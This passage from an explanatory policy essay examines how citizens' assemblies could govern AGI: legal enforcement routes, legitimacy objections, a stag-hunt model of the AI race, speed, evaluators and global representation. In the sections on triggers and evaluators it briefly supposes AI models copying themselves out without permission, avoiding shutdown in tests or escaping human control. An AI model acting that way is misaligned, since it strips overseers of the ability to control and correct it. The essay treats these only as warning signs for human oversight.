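Even East Belgium's duty to reply may conflict with Article 33. In 2020 the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, found a similar plan for Wallonia compatible with the article, partly because it didn't oblige the Walloon parliament to debate the recommendations. East Belgium's decree does impose that obligation. Its sponsors didn't ask the Council of State for an opinion, reportedly because they feared a destructive one. Clarenne thinks the decree is defensible but regards the question as open.

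### What could a decision on AGI attach to?

Suppose an assembly decides that no company may train a model beyond a stated level of ability until independent testers have shown that people can reliably shut it down. Someone with legal power would have to stop any company that went ahead anyway.

**A statute.** The United States constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so an assembly couldn't write federal AI law by itself. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law, but courts are wary of giving final decisions to private people. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a scheme for subsidising telephone and internet service, partly because the private company that helped run it only advised the regulator. A veto over officials' decisions would also be legally doubtful. In 1983 the Court struck down a law that gave one house of Congress such a veto, and an unelected assembly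 would presumably have a weaker case. The constitution also specifies how federal officers must be appointed, and a lottery isn't one of the methods. Members who served for only a few months might not count as officers, but no court has decided this.

A safer design could follow the process Congress used to close military bases. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission proposed a list of closures, and the president could accept or reject only the whole list. If he accepted it, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it within 45 days. Congress didn't block any of the lists in the four rounds from 1991 to 2005. An assembly's rules on AGI could go through the same steps. The president's power to reject the rules would help the scheme survive in court, but it would also let one person block them.

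Congress could also require an AI regulator to follow the assembly or justify its refusal in court. American law already requires the Environmental Protection Agency to explain why when it sets an air-quality standard that differs in an important way from what its scientific advisers recommend. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent back the agency's annual limit for fine particles because the agency hadn't adequately explained why a limit looser than its advisers wanted would protect health. Judges enforcing a similar duty for an assembly couldn't order the regulator to adopt a risk limit, but they could reject a careless or evasive explanation. A later Congress could repeal either arrangement.

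Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any other body, so they couldn't lawfully promise to obey an assembly. The EU's top court has also held since 1958 that EU institutions may not hand wide discretion to outside bodies.

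The European Commission has held panels of randomly chosen citizens since 2022, on subjects such as food waste, and it could hold one on AGI. EU legislators could require the Commission to give a reasoned reply to the panel's recommendations. But the AI Act largely exempts research and development before a company puts a model on the market, so an assembly that wanted to prevent a model from being trained would probably need a new law.

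**Control over American releases.** The White House has already used export controls to hold back two Anthropic models. The president could order officials to apply an assembly's risk limit when they decide which models to clear. This would be quick because it would need no new law, but the president could cancel the order the next day. Courts have little power to review export-control decisions, so people would find it hard to sue if officials quietly stopped applying the limit. Export controls also restrict who may receive a technology, and don't give officials a general power to stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

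A company can restrict itself through its charter or contracts in ways that a government couldn't impose so easily. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets a charter limit what the board may do. Anthropic has set up a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but can choose members of its board. A charter could prohibit the board from training a model past a certain limit without the consent of similar trustees, whose job would be to apply an assembly's decision. Any change to that clause would also need the trustees' consent, so that shareholders couldn't delete it on their own.

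Meta's Oversight Board shows how such a promise can work and how it can be limited. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up, but it only has to reply to the board's advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. An AI company could likewise follow an assembly's decisions on small matters while keeping control of the large ones.

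A company could also sign a contract with an independent trust to pay a large sum if it broke the assembly's limit. American courts usually won't enforce a payment that they regard as a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a sum big enough to deter a trillion-dollar company might look like a punishment. A contract with the company's computing supplier might work better, because the supplier could switch off the computers. Either contract would bind only the companies that signed, and rivals that signed together could be accused of breaking antitrust law.

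Whichever route an assembly used, it would need to write its conclusion precisely. A quarter of Gdańsk's recommendations were so general that nobody could tell whether the city had followed them.

### Lafont's objection

Legal force would make it more important to answer Cristina Lafont, who objects to binding assemblies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Imagine that an assembly votes 100 to 60 to let companies build superintelligence on certain conditions. A woman who wasn't chosen for the assembly opposes the decision. Supporters tell her that people like her studied the question and approved, but 60 of those people disagreed, and she can't know which side she would have joined.

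Lafont's argument is also a problem for anyone who praises assemblies for how much their members learn. The lottery makes the members resemble the public at the start. If the process works, they change their minds while everyone else's views stay the same, so by the end they may no longer think as the public does. Other citizens have to accept the result without having gone through the reasoning, which Lafont calls blind deference. Voters also leave decisions to members of parliament, but they can choose candidates whose positions they know and remove them later, and they can't do either with an assembly.

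Lafont also worries that a policy will fail if the public hasn't been persuaded of it. That risk is greater for a recycling law, which needs millions of people to cooperate, than for a limit on training frontier models, which needs only a few companies to comply. But the next legislature could easily repeal a limit that the public never accepted.

A referendum answers Lafont's objection most directly, since everyone can accept or reject the assembly's proposal. Ársælsson and Gastil make a similar point about Oregon's citizen panels, which inform voters without taking authority away from them. But the final decision in a referendum goes to people who mostly haven't heard the evidence. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, also has no provision for a national referendum.

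If the assembly publishes its reasons, others can check them, so the public defers to it less blindly. Few people will read a long report on AI safety, but a journalist or campaign group can read it for them and point out a bad argument. Some evidence on AGI would be secret, though, and the public would have to take the members' word for what it contained.

Review by elected bodies gives citizens somebody to vote out. But if legislators can overrule an assembly easily, its guidance isn't binding. The base-closure model is a reasonable compromise, because Congress can still reject the recommendations, but only by acting openly and before a deadline.

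Another reply is that people already live under decisions by judges they didn't elect. Lafont accepts that courts can have a place in a democracy, partly because any citizen can bring a case and demand an answer. An assembly could offer something similar by borrowing Gdańsk's petition rule, so that enough signatures would force a new panel to reconsider the decision. If the assembly also had to publish its reasons and face legislative review, the woman in the example would still be bound by a vote she had no part in, but she would have ways to challenge it. She now depends on the decisions of AI executives, whom she also didn't choose and can't remove.

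### Would the losers accept it?

Researchers can test whether people accept an assembly's decision, though whether they should is a moral question. In an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) described different ways of making a political decision. Compared with when politicians decided alone, people supported the political system more when the government adopted all of a mini-public's recommendations and less when it didn't adopt them. A government that expects to reject an assembly's advice on AGI might therefore do better not to ask for it.

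It also matters who people think the members are. Kalayci and colleagues cite a 2020 study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, in which people who saw an assembly's members as "people like me" were more willing to accept its result. Kalayci and colleagues also cite experiments in which an unbalanced membership made an assembly seem less legitimate, though not every study found this. Perceptions of the members may have mattered in British Columbia too, where Fred Cutler and colleagues (2008) found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. But those voters may have differed in other ways, such as following politics more closely.

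These findings are mostly about the public as a whole, and people who dislike the result are harder to win over. In a series of experiments, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that people's acceptance of a decision depended much more on whether they liked it than on how it was made. A fair procedure increased acceptance, but not nearly enough to make up for an unwelcome decision.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) gave 181 online workers decisions that went against their stated preferences on subjects such as the minimum wage. Some first used an interactive display with recordings of other people describing the experiences behind their views. Those who used it rated the decisions as more legitimate and had more respect for people who disagreed with them, though they weren't consistently more willing to talk to them. An assembly could try this by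 publishing its members' stories along with its report.

The display was an AI tool, not an assembly, and the decisions had no effect on anyone's wages. A skilled advertiser could also probably make a bad decision feel legitimate, so that feeling doesn't show that a decision is legitimate. None of these experiments asked people to accept something like a 1% risk of being killed because 100 strangers had voted for it.

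If an assembly voted to restrict AGI, the losers would include companies with billions of dollars at stake. Hearing the members' stories would be unlikely to persuade these companies, which could afford to spend years challenging the decision in court and lobbying legislators to repeal it.

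## Could an assembly keep pace with AI and reach every country that builds it?

A law, charter or contract can bind companies in one country to an assembly's conclusions, but their rivals abroad could keep building AI. A company might also train its next model before the assembly finishes. Hélène Landemore has proposed several solutions to both problems, and her plans have become more hurried since 2023.

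That year, Landemore, Sorota and Tang wanted their global assembly to draw up a universal bill of rights for AI. A group balanced between richer and poorer countries, including leaders in AI and former members of other assemblies, would have designed and governed it. One weakness of the plan is that AI executives would help design a body that might restrain them, even though the United Nations would commission the assembly.

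### A quick consultation first

By August 2026 Landemore doubted that there was time to begin with assemblies. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a process in three tiers:

1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft charter within months, with separate results for each region.
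2. People around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems running the meetings.
3. Countries hold assemblies, and referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the charter.

If time runs out early, the world will at least have the draft. The first tier seems feasible. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

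But chatbot users aren't a representative sample of humanity. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. A bigger survey of chatbot users would miss the same people. Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected them. In the United States, that correction took more than 130 years. If a flawed charter allowed companies to build a superintelligence that escaped human control, nobody could correct the charter later.

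The models that summarise the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those societies. If many people in one region wanted religious leaders to have a say over AI in schools, a model might reduce this to "cultural concerns" and drop it from the draft. Landemore suggests having several models debate one another, which would leave a record of the disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models. It would help more to publish the anonymised answers and let researchers in each region write their own summaries for comparison.

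Landemore asks Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to put resources behind the plan. Their companies would then pay for the consultation, deliver it and summarise the results. The earlier exercise with OpenAI shows the danger, since its organisers deleted a statement that people shouldn't dabble in AI at all. Companies could instead pay into an independent fund and deliver the questions, while someone else wrote them and analysed the answers.

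### A charter without a court

Landemore expects the finished charter to bind governments only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments invoke it, campaigners cite it, and countries that violate it suffer some damage to their reputations. She admits that many countries violate it daily.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had real effects, but they came slowly. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948, and the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law came into force in 1976. A 28-year delay would be too long if AGI is a few years away.

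Landemore adds quicker penalties. Countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals for chips and computing power. These penalties would hurt a medium-sized country that buys its chips abroad, but they would be much harder to use against the United States, because American companies design most advanced chips and own much of the computing power. A coalition could try, since Taiwan manufactures the chips and a Dutch company makes the machines for printing them, but Taiwan and the Netherlands both depend on American military protection.

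### The stag hunt

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed a different role for a global assembly, as a trusted witness in the AI race. They see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main American argument against binding rules, so ending the international race would also remove the companies' best excuse for opposing them.

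They model both races as a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Each developer can "pace", which means going slowly enough to make its systems safe, or it can race. In this table, with invented numbers, A's payoff comes first:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A does better by pacing too (4 instead of 3). If B races, A does better by racing (2 instead of 0). Both outcomes are stable, and two developers who would both prefer to pace can end up racing because neither trusts the other. If A thinks that B will pace with probability q, A should pace when:

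4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 2/3

A witness with no power to punish B can still change A's decision. Suppose A is 50% sure that B is pacing, so A races. A witness then reports that B is keeping its promise. If the witness would say this 90% of the time when it's true and 20% of the time when it's false, A should become about 82% sure and should pace. If B's influence over the witness raises that 20% to 60%, A should be only 60% sure and should keep racing.

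Trust becomes harder as the number of developers grows. In Landemore and Tang's stag hunt, the stag escapes if even one hunter leaves. With six companies, each has to rely on the other five. If each of those five is 90% likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Pacing makes sense for a company only if each of the other five is more than 92% likely to pace.

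The argument also holds only if no developer would rather win the race alone than pace with the others. If a developer that raced while the others paced got 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the others do. Even a perfectly honest witness would not change that. Somebody would have to penalize racing by more than one point.

Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. People who expect a rushed superintelligence to escape its makers' control should agree. A general who thinks the first country to build one will dominate the others permanently would put the value of winning at 5 or higher. People in the same government may disagree about this, so nobody can be sure which game they are playing.

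History suggests that witnesses help when both sides already want a deal. Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years stationed outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. In Iraq, by contrast, inspections did not prevent a war. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and the United States invaded within two weeks.

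All of those inspectors were specialists, and a citizens' assembly couldn't replace them, because its members can't look at a data centre and tell what the computers are training. Landemore and Tang would leave verification to evaluators inside the companies, but rivals won't be reassured while each company sets its own risk thresholds. An assembly could set the thresholds instead, hear the evaluators' findings in public and announce whether each company had kept its promises. That would make it harder for a company to hide a bad report or redefine a promise. But the assembly wouldn't catch a secret training run that the evaluators had missed, and its announcement would give their mistake more authority.

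### Is an assembly too slow?

Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggested that a company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days (about 9 to 13 weeks) after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

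| Process | Time taken | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's online assembly on fraudulent adverts, 2024 | 1 day | Discussion only |
| Average citizens' jury | 5 weeks | First to last meeting |
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 11 weeks | First to last meeting |
| South Korean reactor panel, 2017 | About 13 weeks | Committee's launch to its recommendation |
| German food assembly, 2023–2024 | 41 weeks | Parliament's vote to final report |
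| Average citizens' assembly | 47 weeks | First to last meeting |

An ordinary assembly is far too slow to judge each model during such a wait. The Korean panel would only just have finished in time, and critics thought it was rushed.

Taiwan provides the most encouraging example of a fast assembly. In March 2024, about 450 randomly chosen people met online for a day to discuss adverts that used faked images of celebrities to swindle people. Tang, whose ministry ran the meeting, recounts that an AI model combined the proposals from 44 online rooms, that 85% of members agreed with the package and that the rest said they could live with it. Parliament passed a law that July, and impersonation adverts fell by 94% within a year, though the law may not have caused the whole fall. The topic also suited a one-day meeting because everybody had seen the adverts and almost nobody defended them. Members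 considering AGI would need several days just to hear the main disagreements.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may usefully slow things down just enough for people to reach legitimate decisions. This works only if someone makes the companies wait. Companies now decide for themselves how long to wait, and Anthropic has promised 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes this as hopelessly short. He supposes that, once AI starts improving itself, a critical level of ability might be six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, less than the Korean panel took. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, enough for one full assembly on the general rules.

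Some critics of Amodei want much more time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a deal with China. If he is right and governments act on it, an assembly's slowness would hardly matter, because a year of meetings would fit within a pause of several years. The assembly would come too late to decide whether to start the pause, but it could help decide when to end it.

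### Standing assemblies and agreed triggers

Much of the delay comes before anyone deliberates, when organisers raise money, write the question, send invitations and teach the basics. A standing assembly would do this in advance. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes overseeing AGI with parallel juries on safety, the economy, rights and shared global resources, and a further jury to settle conflicts between them. It argues that each could reconvene very quickly.

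Permanent members would know more, but companies would also know whom to lobby. Ancient Athens enrolled 6,000 jurors each year, and by the fourth century BC it was assigning them to courts by lot on the morning of a trial, so that nobody knew beforehand whom to bribe. An AI assembly could train 500 people a year and draw 150 of them when a decision came up. Even if a third of the pool were busy or ill at short notice, more than 300 would remain. Pool members would need refresher sessions, because some participants in earlier studies quickly lost their advantage and because AI changes quickly.

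Even a trained panel can't meet overnight. One way to set the advance limits that Xiyue recommends is an agreed trigger, which could work as follows:

1. The assembly names an event, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer without permission.
2. Independent evaluators decide whether the event has happened.
3. The company must stop training and using the model within a day.
4. A panel drawn from the trained pool meets within three weeks and decides whether the pause should continue.

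The assembly would also have to say what happens if the panel can't decide in time. If the pause lapses automatically, a company could end it just by delaying the panel, but if it continues automatically, one false alarm could hold back a harmless model for months.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test detects 80% of the dangerous ones but also goes off for 10% of the safe ones. It will stop 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so only about 30% of the alarms will be real, and it will miss 2 dangerous models. This is a reason to make the first pause short and automatic and to leave longer ones to a panel that can examine what happened. But a trigger covers only dangers that someone has thought of, and a superintelligence might behave in ways that nobody anticipated.

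### What could members learn about secret models?

The most important evidence is often about models the public can't use. A company may use a model in its own research long before releasing it, and governments may classify what they know about the model's ability to hack or help make weapons.

Members could apply for security clearance, but the checks can take months and would reject some of the people chosen by lottery, making the assembly less representative. It might be better for cleared evaluators to see the evidence and report to the members. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that create them, so what they can report may depend on their contracts. Anthropic has given six staff of the testing organisation METR access like that of its own employees. Anthropic says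 it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants legislation to require evaluators of this kind. The same legislation could include an assembly among the bodies they must report to.

Members wouldn't need to see the secrets. They could agree on a list of questions before the evaluators started work, such as whether the model tried to avoid being switched off in any test, how many tests the evaluators ran, and whether the company refused them access to anything. The evaluators could answer without revealing how to build the model or hack a power station. The assembly could also treat a refusal to answer as a failed test, so that companies wouldn't benefit from withholding answers.

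The members would still have to trust a summary. British courts have faced this problem in national security cases, where a "special advocate" with clearance sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't. The advocate can argue that the government should disclose more of the evidence, but generally can't discuss it with that person after reading it. An assembly could appoint similar advocates, perhaps one worried about AI and one keen on it, to check that the evaluators' summary was fair.

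An assembly within one country could hear summaries of how that country's most powerful AI systems work. A global assembly would include Chinese and American members, and neither government would want the other's citizens to hear even a summary. The global assembly would therefore probably have less evidence than a national one, even though it would cover more countries.

### Drawing lots for the whole world

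Organisers have held one large global assembly, alongside the UN climate talks in 2021. They chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local organisations recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery picked one person from each group so that the assembly roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and attitude to climate change. Members from 49 countries met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, many with a local host beside them to interpret and handle the technology. They presented a declaration at the talks, but it had little visible influence on what governments agreed.

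The assembly showed that organisers can bring together people who share no language and have very different incomes, but 100 people is very few to represent eight billion. By population, an assembly of 100 would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. A purely random draw would include no Americans about one time in 70, and nobody from Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, about three times in four. Organisers could reserve extra seats for countries that build AI, but people elsewhere face the same danger and could fairly object. An assembly of 1,000 would have about 42 Americans but would be much more expensive.

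Translation takes time as well as money. If interpreters repeat each remark after the speaker, 68 hours of meetings contain only about 34 hours of discussion. Translation can also change the meaning of a question. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as German uses *Sicherheit*. If members were asked whether AI should be "safe", some might think of a system that obeys its operators and others of one that foreign spies can't steal. Organisers would have to explain such terms with examples and check that members understood them the same way.

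### Would China take part?

An assembly without Chinese members couldn't reassure the US government that China was slowing down. But the Chinese government could block recruitment, replace the people chosen by lot with its own candidates, or punish members for what they said. Even without threats, Chinese members might censor themselves, particularly on whether the Communist Party should control superintelligence.

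China has allowed some deliberation by lot. In 2005 the township of Zeguo, with help from James Fishkin, asked more than 200 randomly chosen residents which building projects, such as sewage works, it should fund, and local leaders largely followed their priorities. But those projects were a much safer subject politically than control over a strategic technology.

Private votes and anonymous written contributions would give members some protection, though not from an official in the room. Organisers should also publish how votes varied within each large country. If 17 Chinese members gave identical answers to 30 questions while members from everywhere else disagreed among themselves, readers would know to discount the Chinese members' answers.

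Governments already discuss AI in separate places. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes two meetings within about six weeks, a G7 summit in France where leaders met AI executives and a UN meeting in Geneva for all 193 member states. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* reports that Xi Jinping then opened China's own AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, which included talks on global governance with representatives of dozens of countries. The UN is one of the few hosts that both the US and China might accept. An assembly funded by American AI companies would give China an easy reason to stay away.

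### Attaching citizens to the UN talks

Landemore and others have long wanted a permanent global assembly. Patel and Wilson write in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that one is being set up, with climate as its first subject. For AI, a coalition of universities and non-profits is campaigning for a "Citizens' Track", which would regularly feed public deliberation into international talks. The idea comes from a similar track launched at the 2025 climate talks in Brazil, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

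The coalition published its plan on 6 July 2026, as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks funders to support both local community assemblies and deliberation across borders. He also asks UN leaders to create "docking points", places in the official process where leaders would have to hear, consider and engage with the assemblies' conclusions. This requirement resembles East Belgium's duty to reply, but no law backs it.

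Supporters can draw on plenty of experience. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a new collection of more than 80 public exercises on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The exercises used different questions and methods, and many participants weren't chosen by lottery, so their answers can't be combined into a world opinion. The seed money came from the university, the Swiss foreign ministry and two smaller organisations, so the project doesn't depend on AI companies. Partners have done much of the remaining work for free.

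The project is still at an early stage. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026) reports that in May the organisers were drafting partnership agreements and raising money. In September they were holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to Citizens' Track on AI. The next opportunities are the second UN dialogue, in New York, and an AI summit in Switzerland, both in 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue's new co-chairs are now planning the months ahead, so they could still add a place for the assembly's input.

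An annual dialogue can't supervise AI models when companies train new ones every few months, and the UN can't order the United States or China to stop. The UN could ask an assembly a narrower question, such as which events in any country should trigger an international review, and require governments to respond publicly to the assembly's proposals by a fixed date. The United States and China could both reject the proposals, but they would have to explain which warning signs they wouldn't act on.
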